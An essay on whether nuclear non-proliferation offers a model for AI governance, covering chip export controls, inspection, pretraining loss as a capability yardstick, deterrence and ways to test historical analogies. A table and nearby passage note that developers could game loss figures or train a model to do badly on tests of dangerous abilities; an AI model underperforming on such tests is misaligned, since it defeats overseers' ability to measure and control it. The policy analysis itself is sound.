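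Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). Four of the eight countries on McNamara's list built them, though South Africa dismantled its six around 1990. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, also built them.

### How the regime works

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Uranium ore is fairly common, but only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and bomb-makers usually want about 90%. If an enrichment plant recovers a little over half of the uranium-235, getting 25 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb, takes about six tonnes of natural uranium. Mines produce some ten thousand times that every year. Enrichment is the hard part, because it takes thousands of precisely made centrifuges. Plutonium comes from reactors, and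 separating it from spent fuel also takes a specialised plant.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a bargain between states that had the bomb and states that did not. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons but had to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The others promised not to build any and to accept inspection, and in return they kept the right to civil nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

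The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) explains that they visit civil sites, such as power stations and research reactors, to make sure that states without nuclear weapons are not moving material to military use. Each state declares its material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then check the declaration much as an auditor checks a company's stock:

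material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120, ships 100 and ends with 518, 2 kilograms are missing. The IAEA compares such figures with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect a loss of that size within about a month, since a state with a finished design might need only weeks to build a weapon. This is harder at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also use cameras, seals and frequent visits.

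Counting declared material does not reveal a site that a state hides. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a complex they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared work. Iran's hidden programme came to light in 2002. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that sanctions and the 2015 nuclear deal followed, and that the United States later undermined the deal by withdrawing. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it relies on governments to act.

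Nobody can say exactly how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and American pressure helped to end weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. People also credit the shock of Hiroshima, but RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls it too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the bomb from spreading. The treaty came 23 years later, after the superpowers had seen a wave of new nuclear states approaching. This weakens the objection, raised by critics of the AI comparison, that AI has had no such shock.

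People draw three arguments about AI from this history. The first is that governments can control a technology by controlling a scarce material. The second is that international inspectors can check whether everyone complies. The third, which comes more from the Cold War than from the treaty, is that rivals can manage a race by deterring each other.

### Chips in place of uranium

In a 2024 work that Hatz reviews, Girish Sastry and colleagues compared advanced chips with enriched uranium. They argued that chips give governments leverage that data and algorithms do not, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their production, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

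Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue against using the nuclear regime as a model for AI in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They call the regime an export cartel, which works only while its members control something everyone else needs. They expect Chinese companies to eventually learn to make advanced chips, and better algorithms to reduce how many chips a developer needs.

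They may well be right about both, but they make the nuclear case look simpler than it was. They write that nuclear technology depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials", but the bottleneck was enrichment, and that spread too. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Chips are a tighter chokepoint for now, because only one company makes the machines for the best chips, while about a dozen countries can enrich uranium.

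They are harder to count in a useful way, though. The amount of uranium in a bomb depends mostly on physics. The number of chips in a training run depends on how long the developer will wait and how good its methods are. A leading chip from 2022 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. To do 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days, it would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips

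A developer with 8,000 chips could do the same work in a year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the 90-day run would take 4,000 chips two years later.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. A crate of them in an airport warehouse looks like any other crate of electronics. A data centre with 32,000 chips is hard to hide from a satellite, however, because it draws as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes.

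The smuggling record reflects this. In 1994 Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a parked car in Prague. This was one of the largest seizures on record, at about a tenth of a significant quantity. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. A single developer with all 140,000 could do four of those 90-day runs at once, if the chips were as fast as the one in the calculation. The estimate is rough, and police do not catch every uranium smuggler, but nobody thinks that smugglers move several bombs' worth of uranium a year.

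The US government has also changed its position on what to restrict. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. A year later Congress was moving to ban sales of the newer Blackwell chips.

The controls may still have had some effect. They could explain why Moonshot ran short of computing capacity after launching Kimi K3, though popular American services run short too. Even AI Frontiers accepts that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and asks how the country should use it.

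The comparison with uranium becomes much weaker once a developer has trained a model. Nuclear controls worked because every additional weapon needed its own supply of the scarce material. The same is true of training, since every new leading model takes a great many chips, but not of copying. A developer can make a thousand copies of a model's weights within hours, while a thousand bombs require a thousand times as much uranium as one. Sastry and colleagues concede that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Chip controls can limit who trains the best models and how many users each company can serve, but they do little to stop one person from running a published model on rented chips.

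The nuclear treaty also gave countries without the bomb something in return for promising not to build it, while American chip controls offer China nothing. Hatz describes one proposal to fix this, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which member states would regulate their own leading developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict chips only for countries that don't join. Those countries might still resent the arrangement, as many resent the nuclear treaty for dividing the world into countries that may have the bomb and countries that may not.

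### What inspectors would check

Soon after ChatGPT's release, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and Sam Altman suggested one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors and can shut them down (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The IAEA instead inspects countries that have promised not to build weapons, and it does not police the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers. An exact copy of the IAEA for AI would inspect countries without leading AI developers and leave out the United States and China, which have most of those developers.

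*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticises people in AI for confusing two kinds of verification. The IAEA inspects a state's civil nuclear programme to check that it isn't being used for military purposes. In arms control, states check whether other states are keeping an agreement. This can be extremely intrusive, as when American and Soviet inspectors were stationed outside each other's missile factories, or entirely remote, as with the sensor network that detects nuclear tests. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to slow AI development would need arms control verification.

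Panda and McKeon think definitions and mechanics are tedious but critical, and the history of the test ban supports this. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 a single number separated the American and Soviet positions on banning all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets offered three. The two sides had not even agreed what an inspection would involve, such as how large an area the inspectors could search. That summer they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but still allowed tests underground.

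Something permitted can also look like something forbidden. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that had an identical first stage, though the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart inside their canisters by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. A training run for a model that designs vaccines and one for a model that designs viruses could use the same chips and electricity and much of the same data.

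Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He thinks verifying an AI agreement could become no harder than nuclear verification has been, if the agreement concentrates on hardware and governments prepare the methods in advance. His case is strongest for development that relies on thousands of specialised chips in one place, and weaker for anything a developer can do with a few chips, including running a finished model.

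People disagree about whether technology is the main obstacle. The Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, says nonproliferation happened largely because engineers built the tools to verify it. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles were political, and the record supports them. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia had inspections, satellite monitoring and data exchanges, but Russia still suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

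They still advise doing the technical work before politicians ask for it. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test site, and two years later both countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of tests. AI developers seem to agree. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first.

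### Perplexity as a yardstick

Computing power is already becoming a poor measure for inspectors to use, though it is the obvious candidate because they can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and in many cases far fewer. A limit at 10²⁶, the threshold in the Biden administration's export rule, would have missed these models, including some that advanced the state of the art.

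OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different yardstick on 22 November. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text one fragment at a time. If the model gives the correct fragment i a probability pᵢ, its loss over N fragments is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, for which lower is better. GPT-3.5's perplexity was about 2.7, so its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between 2.7 equally likely fragments. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits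 and not to cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough.

Perplexity has an advantage over counting chips because it falls whether a developer uses more computing power or uses the same amount more efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate metric and quotes a commenter who thinks it is much better than computing power alone for this reason.

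Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan warned that if developers agreed to cap only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He also thought loss would be easy to game.

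A kilogram of plutonium is the same in Nevada and Siberia, but the two companies each measure loss on their own private code, so their figures are not comparable. A neutral body could hold a common test text, much as the IAEA has its own laboratories. It would still have to adjust for how each model divides text, because a loss of 0.8 per fragment is 0.20 per character if the fragments average four characters and 0.27 if they average three. A company under a ceiling would also want a bad score, and could get one by leaving some code out of pretraining and teaching the model to program afterwards.

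| What inspectors could count | Why it is useful | How a developer could get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips | They are physical and few companies make them | Smuggle them, rent them abroad or need fewer |
| Calculations in training | Inspectors can estimate them from chips and time | Use better methods, or distil another model |
| Pretraining loss | It includes gains from better methods | Choose the test text, or rely on later training |
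| Results on tests of dangerous abilities | They are closest to the harm | Test carelessly, or train a model to do badly |

None of these is as good as weighing plutonium, because none has a fixed relation to the damage someone could do. An agreement could combine several, so that a developer who evaded one would still be detected by another. It would also need someone to do the checking. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's leaders named no outside verifier when they backed the idea on 30 November, while Kaplan suggested putting evaluators inside the companies.

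People who want to regulate AI within one country face the same gap. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would have government agencies sort AI models into hazard levels within six months, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. The idea comes from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities. Those categories depend on how much radioactive material a building holds, which can be weighed, whereas the agencies would have to rely on tests to classify AI models. The rest of the proposal would put independent examiners inside the companies, as regulators do at nuclear plants. This part transfers more easily because it needs no such unit of measurement.

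### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with the American plan for international control. An international authority would run all dangerous nuclear work, from mining onwards. The United States would give up its weapons only after the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them before discussing controls. Neither country would go first, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

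People usually take this as a warning against plans that lock in one country's lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, apply the warning to AI. Other researchers in the review also blame the growing hostility between the two countries, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, so lock-in alone may not have been enough to make the plan fail.

Whether the warning applies depends on the AI proposal. A ceiling on capability binds the leader first and lets everyone else catch up to that ceiling, so in that respect it is the opposite of the Baruch Plan. But if the United States accepted a ceiling and kept the chip controls that hold China below it, Beijing would have good reason to see the arrangement as another Baruch Plan.

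### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The other way to manage a race is by threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower attacked because the other would have destroyed it in return. In their version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), countries would sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence that would let it dominate them, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing data centres. The threat is meant to deter every country from trying. Supporters can say that MAIM already partly describes the world, since data centres are large, fragile and easy to find, and states already hack each other.

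MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, using submarines that the attack could not destroy. Under MAIM, a state has to guess what is happening inside a building and strike before its rival succeeds. The preventive strike is a better nuclear precedent. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by starting a larger and more secret weapons programme.

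Guessing is dangerous when the stakes are high. Suppose a government thinks a rival's success would be 20 times as bad for it as the consequences of an attack. A simple calculation of expected harm would favor attacking whenever the government puts the rival's chance of success above 1 in 20. At that threshold, 19 of every 20 attacks would hit a project that would have failed anyway. A country could therefore hold back and still get bombed, which removes much of its reason to hold back. Panda and McKeon make the related point that verification is partly meant to spare governments from planning for the worst case. MAIM would work better with good verification, but a country that could verify its rival's restraint would have less need for threats.

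An attack would also do less lasting damage to an AI project than to a nuclear programme. Bombing an enrichment plant destroys centrifuges that took years to make, whereas a developer whose data centre is bombed can carry on with rented chips and a copy of the weights kept elsewhere. Sabotage could delay a training run that needed one enormous site, but it would do little against a finished model.

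### What the critics say

Besides noting that AI lacks a scarce input, Horowitz and Kahn object that it is far more general than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and matters to governments mainly as a weapon. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. This is good advice for preventing accidents, because airlines want their planes to be safe, but it is less useful against deliberate misuse, such as someone trying to crash a plane.

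Some writers were unsure in June 2025 whether AI would really help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, and compared it with other things that make weapons easier to get, such as more physics PhDs. But a PhD takes years and produces one physicist, while a company can run a million copies of a model. The following month, OpenAI turned on its strongest biological safeguards for a new agent without waiting for definite proof that the agent could help a novice do severe harm.

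Their other objection is that AI becomes useful by degrees, while even one crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence might be an exception. The objection counts heavily against MAIM, since a country that improves its AI a little every month never does anything that clearly calls for an attack. It counts less against controls on particular abilities, some of which improve in jumps, as hacking did in April 2026.

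Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks other critics have neglected command, safety and the Manhattan Project when comparing AI with nuclear weapons. She finds the comparison partly helpful on command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Many Americans dislike both arrangements, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. But the harm from a model comes later, through the people who use it. She quotes Panda and LaRoche's argument in *Foreign Affairs* that nothing in the nuclear world resembles giving the public a powerful tool that anyone can improve. A chief executive's decision is also less final than a president's. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick got Fable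 5 switched off within hours.

AI developers cannot yet make safety claims about a model's behaviour as precise as those nuclear engineers make about weapons. American designers must show that if a weapon's explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a fire or a plane crash, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT is no more than one in a million. They can state the accident, the limit and the probability because they understand how the weapon works.

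Politicians like the Manhattan Project because it won a race. Gibbons notes that a congressional commission recommended a similar programme for advanced AI in 2024, and that the energy secretary called the competition "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later. The original was a secret government project with one customer, whereas private companies now have most of the people, patents and money, as Poneman (2024) points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*. The history of the race also weakens the case for repeating it. The scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but the project continued even after Allied intelligence had found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near one.

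Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, complains more broadly that people choose such comparisons because they are secretly comforting, since the nuclear arms race ended without a nuclear war. That fairly describes some speeches, but hardly describes people who compare AI with the bomb to alarm others.

### Hatz's reply

Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list but argues that the comparison is still useful. In the 43 works she reviews, researchers use nuclear history as a source of concepts such as deterrence and stability, as a warning about what to avoid, and as a way to widen the range of policies that people will consider. They seldom argue that AI needs the same treaty as the bomb because the two are alike. None of these uses requires a close likeness, and the differences can even help, since working out why IAEA inspections would fail for software teaches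 something about AI.

Her reply is strongest on the third use. In 1946 serious people proposed handing the most powerful weapon in the world to an international authority, so proposing the same for AI is not absurd, whether or not it would succeed. But the same history makes crash programmes and preventive strikes look respectable too.

Concepts need more care, because a borrowed word can imply a prediction. "Deterrence" implies that threats produce restraint, which depends on conditions such as knowing when a rival has crossed a line. Hatz treats MAIM as a case of researchers successfully reimagining a concept for AI, but much of the original concept was lost in the process.

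Warnings also need a determining relation. "The Baruch Plan failed because it locked in a lead, so an AI plan that does the same will fail" predicts from one case, as does "inspections worked for uranium, so they will work for chips". The warning about the Baruch Plan is plausible because we can name the cause of the failure and see that it may operate again. If nobody has checked the cause, a warning deserves no more trust than a hopeful comparison.

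Hatz's sample also limits the reply, because she left out works that discussed the comparison without seriously engaging with a nuclear case or theory, which is how most politicians and journalists use it. Her findings show that careful people can learn from nuclear history without assuming that AI is like a bomb, but they are not evidence for a minister's call for an IAEA for AI that doesn't specify what its inspectors would count.

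## How to test whether a comparison holds

A minister who wants an atomic agency for AI and a programmer who says that nobody can contain code are both making predictions, and their listeners need a way to check them. The Institute for Law & AI found that people adopt or attack comparisons so quickly that they are often confused about how to evaluate them. The six steps below are one way to evaluate a comparison, and several come from Neustadt and May's *Thinking in Time* (1986).

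Every step uses the example of whether a developer should need a licence before publishing the weights of a model above a set level of capability. Suppose an American agency would issue the licence after testing the model for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and hosted models would not need one.

### Write out the premises

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives an example of an argument that lacks a determining relation. The argument is that governments should regulate AI because they regulate cigarettes, and AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good. It does not explain why governments regulate cigarettes, so readers cannot tell whether the same reason applies to AI.

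People who oppose the licence often say that America tried licensing code in the 1990s and it didn't work. Written out in full, their argument is:

1. American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption.
2. The people officials most wanted to stop got strong encryption anyway.
3. They could get it because equally good programs came from people the rule did not reach.
4. Equally good models will come from developers the licence does not reach.
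5. So the people officials most want to stop will get dangerous models anyway.

The comparison with PGP relies on the claim that a rule fails against determined people when they can get an equally good product from someone it doesn't bind. Whether such a product will exist for AI depends on Chinese developers, and a person could answer that question without knowing about PGP.

Writing out the argument also shows what "didn't work" means. The export rules did keep strong encryption from most ordinary browser users, and a licence that worked equally well might prevent much proportional harm. The argument is much stronger for threshold harm.

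### List what bears on the determining relation

Before officials discussed any analogy, Neustadt and May wanted them to list what they knew, what was unclear and what they were presuming. Donato (2024) explains in *A Framework for Foresight* that this was meant to slow the "plunge toward action".

For the licence, we know that nobody can withdraw published weights, that users can remove a model's safeguards, and that most of the best open-weight models come from China. We don't know how well an agency could measure dangerous abilities, how many people would use an open model to attack someone, or whether Chinese developers will keep publishing their best models. Opponents of the licence presume that these developers will, and often treat this as known, but a company can stop publishing whenever it likes, and Meta has already become more selective.

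The next step is to list similarities and differences. According to Donato, May thought that people who had found fewer than three of each should keep talking. This helps prevent haste, but adding irrelevant similarities doesn't strengthen a comparison. The last column of this table therefore shows whether each item affects the supply of equally good alternatives.

| Encryption in the 1990s and AI models now | Type | Does it affect the supply of alternatives? |
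| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign developers make competitive products | Likeness | Yes |
| Anyone with a copy can make another | Likeness | Yes, because one supplier can serve everyone |
| Officials see a threat to national security | Likeness | No |
| One person could write PGP, but a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars | Difference | Yes, because few developers could replace a missing model |
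| People can read source code but not weights | Difference | No, though it matters to the free-speech argument |
| Encryption protects its user, while a model can help its user attack others | Difference | No, though it makes failure more costly |

The relevant items support different conclusions, so the list can't settle the argument. But it does give a reason to measure how long it takes someone outside the agency's reach to publish an equally good model, because refusing a licence delays a dangerous ability only until then.

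The lags that Raschka and AISI measured allow a rough estimate of how much time refusing a licence would gain. Refusing Amazon a licence for Ergo would have gained none, because a better Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was already available to download. If OpenAI had wanted to publish its best model, a refusal might have gained about three months in general ability, or four to seven months in hacking if AISI's estimate of that lag is still accurate. The comparison with encryption therefore holds for Ergo, but for a few months it would not hold for OpenAI's best model.

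### Look for similar cases that ended differently

One case can't show which of its features caused the outcome. Someone who thinks encryption escaped control because it was easy to copy should look for something else that was easy to copy but that a government did control.

American companies have needed a licence to operate private imaging satellites since the 1980s, and for years the government barred them from selling their sharpest pictures. The companies obeyed, even though a picture is as easy to copy as a program. In 2014, as foreign competitors were catching up, the government let them sell images showing details as small as 25 centimetres, down from 50. Since 2020 the conditions of a licence have depended partly on whether comparable images are available elsewhere.

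Easy copying did not defeat this control, and officials loosened it as other suppliers improved. That supports the determining relation in the encryption argument. It also suggests setting the threshold for an AI licence just above the best model already available and revising it regularly. The comparison is limited, though, because a leaked picture shows only one place on one day, while a single copy of a model's weights gives whoever holds it all of the model's capabilities.

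Cryptography is a second case. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, describes how the National Security Agency tried in the 1970s to stop the National Science Foundation from funding research on codes. The agency also warned an engineers' association that a symposium would break the munitions rules. The press portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency tried talking to researchers in public instead, and the two sides agreed that limited security review of research was legitimate.

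This is closer than the later export rules to a licence for publishing weights, because it concerned review before publication. Vermeer says that it worked at first but broke down when businesses came to need encryption and felt that officials were excluding them from decisions. On this reading, the determining relation in the encryption story is different, and a control fails once the people it binds stop accepting it. The licence would then start with poor prospects, because more than 230 organisations have already signed a letter against broad limits on open models.

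Genetic engineering provides two similar cases with different outcomes. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that a modified microbe might spread cancer. They called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments. Paul Berg, one of the scientists behind the pause, later wrote that laboratories everywhere observed it. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for restarting the work. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, despite his country's regulations and earlier appeals from other scientists. Some researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him.

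Neither case involved a material as scarce as enriched uranium. Vermeer attributes the different outcomes to the people involved and the subject of the dispute. The earlier researchers were a small group discussing technical safety, while embryo editing involved more people, more money and ethical questions they could not agree on. Few companies can train a leading AI model, so licensing them resembles the earlier case in that respect. But embryo editing shows what a single defector can do, and a single developer that publishes its model's weights makes the model available to everyone.

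Supporters of a licence should search just as hard for cases that weaken their argument. Controls on a scarce input, for example, do little if one supplier breaks them. In the early 1980s, only a few companies made milling machines precise enough for quiet submarine propellers, and Western export rules barred them from selling the machines to the Soviet Union. Toshiba Machine sold them anyway, using false paperwork.

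### Run rival comparisons

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He asks whether each one poses safety or security risks, has both military and civilian uses, is hard for newcomers to develop, and has physical parts that someone can control. For nuclear technology, he answers yes to all four. Encryption also had risks and both kinds of use, but newcomers could easily develop it and it had no physical parts worth controlling.

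The licence would apply at publication, which is when the answers to these questions change. Before then, a leading model resembles nuclear technology on all four counts, and afterwards it resembles encryption, because chip controls no longer do much to contain it. People who argue about whether AI is like uranium or like PGP may be thinking of the same model at different times.

Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any policy that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights, because encryption controls failed and brought security into conflict with economic strength. For technology that is dangerous but easy to develop, he prefers an approach like the one used for genetic engineering, in which bodies that researchers trust help them agree on rules. If AI were very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments could monitor,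 he thinks parts of the nuclear model might suit it. If the risks were minimal, he would leave most of the governance to private standards bodies, as the American government did with the internet.

His advice about weights is sound for models that have already spread, but it less clearly applies to weights that only the developer has. He also chose his four cases mainly because influential people were already proposing them as examples for AI policy to follow, so they are useful for testing popular arguments but are not a fair sample of how controls on technology turn out.

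The five fights give these answers about the licence. Social media appears twice because people draw opposite lessons from it.

| Frame | Usual answer | Premise it rests on | Does the premise hold for this question? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption | No licence | Equally good versions will come from people the rule does not reach | Yes for models no better than the best foreign open ones; not yet for stronger models |
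| Open-source software | No licence | Outsiders can find the faults and repair them for everyone | Partly; they can find faults, but their repairs don't reach other people's copies |
| Digital rights management | No licence, because locks always break | The user holds both the lock and what it protects | Yes, but this is a reason to check a model before release |
| Social media, as a case of acting too late | Licence | Harm becomes hard to undo, and an early rule would have prevented it | Published weights are even harder to undo; nobody has shown that the rule would work |
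| Social media, as a case of censorship | No licence | Whoever controls the rules will favour some opinions | Not if the agency tests only for abilities such as hacking |
| Nuclear weapons | Licence | A few suppliers control a scarce input that inspectors can measure | Yes for the chips used in training; no for copies, and capability has no reliable unit |

Counting the answers would be a mistake, because some of the premises are false for AI and one supports the opposite conclusion. People cite DRM to argue that restrictions are pointless because users can always remove them. If that is true of a model's safeguards, the only time to decide whether users should have the model is before its release.

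The remaining premises support the conclusion that a licence could delay the spread of a dangerous ability if it applied before publication, no equally capable model were already available, and testers could tell which models were above the licensing threshold. They don't establish whether a few months' delay is worth what researchers, small companies and defenders would lose by waiting for those models.

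### Make a dated prediction

Neustadt and May also asked officials what odds they would give on their own forecasts. The same question is useful for comparisons, because a vague comparison can't be proved wrong. If someone says that AI "will get out, as encryption did", nothing that happens in the next ten years has to count against the claim.

A better version would be that by 30 June 2027 a developer outside the United States will have published the weights of a model that matches Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's hacking tests. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, and a lag of four to seven months would put the match no later than about January 2027, so the June date allows for some delay.

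Suppose that someone who argues from encryption gives this a 90% chance, while someone who argues from nuclear weapons expects chip controls to hold Chinese developers back and gives it 30%. If it happens, a listener who had thought the two comparisons equally good should now favour encryption by

0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3 to 1

If the event doesn't happen, the listener should favour the nuclear comparison by 0.7 to 0.1, or 7 to 1. The percentages are invented, and one result would not settle the dispute. But the exercise makes both people name an event they disagree about. A forecast that AI companies will lobby against the licence would be useless, because both would expect it.

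### Swap the sides

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy told his advisers that the Soviet missiles in Cuba were as dangerous as if the United States had suddenly started putting missiles in Turkey. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, replied, "Well we did, Mr. President." *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), a reader's summary of *Thinking in Time*, highlights this exchange. Kennedy's comparison was good, but he hadn't noticed that it described something his own side had done.

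The last step is to ask whether the comparison would still seem convincing if it helped the other side. For example, nobody can recall published weights. An opponent of the licence may conclude that rules are futile, but the same fact supports a check before publication, when the developer can still withhold the weights. Someone who accepts the fact only as an argument against rules probably had another reason for opposing them.

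Supporters can fail this test too. If they cite nuclear inspections as proof that governments can control a dangerous technology, they also have to accept that those inspectors had physical material to weigh. They could also imagine China issuing the licences, so that an American start-up building on Kimi, a Chinese model, would depend on officials in Beijing for its next model, much as foreign customers would depend on Washington for American ones.

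### Whether to use comparisons at all

Some critics think that looking for better analogies is a mistake. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, argued that people should ask how a thing works inside instead of what it resembles. A computer chip adds because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that their arrangement of transistors would do it. Its likeness to an abacus doesn't explain this, since the chip would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus.

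Yudkowsky was taking part in a dispute over the "outside view", which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases, known as its reference class. Taking the inside view means predicting from the details of the case itself. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took about 55. They would probably have made better forecasts by asking how long earlier theses had taken. Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for routine tasks, where the same causes produce each case, but thought it failed when the new case differed more from the earlier ones. He thought it failed most reliably when people had a motive for choosing one reference class over another.

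How the licence looks depends on the choice of reference class. It looks hopeless beside attempts to stop people from sharing software, such as PGP and DeCSS, but normal beside the approval that medicines and aircraft need before they go on sale. Security review before publication has a mixed record. It worked for a time with cryptography research. In 1979, however, the American government sued to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then gave up when a newspaper printed similar information. In 2011 government advisers asked two journals to withhold details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets, but they changed their minds the next year and the journals published both papers.

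All three descriptions of the licence are true, so the outside view alone doesn't determine which one to use. Someone who reports only one reference class has made the most important decision before presenting any evidence.

The economist Robin Hanson, whose forecasts had helped start the dispute, replied that a similarity that looks superficial to one person may reveal a shared cause to someone who knows the right theory. He had used ideas from research on economic growth to compare the arrival of intelligent machines with that of farming and industry. Another reader pointed out that the inside view can also introduce bias, since anyone can build a detailed story that reaches the conclusion they want. A third suggested that the outside view is justified when cases are interchangeable, meaning that knowing their order would not change the forecast. That is roughly true of student theses but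 not of the five fights, which is a reason to learn from the fights' causes rather than their average result.

Yudkowsky's main example has aged badly. He wrote that building a neural network and expecting it to think was like building a computer in the shape of a little person and expecting it to walk, but the leading AI models are now neural networks. He was right that resembling the brain didn't prove a network would think, but the resemblance turned out to be a good reason to try. The lack of a known mechanism was a weak reason to expect failure, and the lack of an exact precedent is likewise a weak reason to dismiss a policy.

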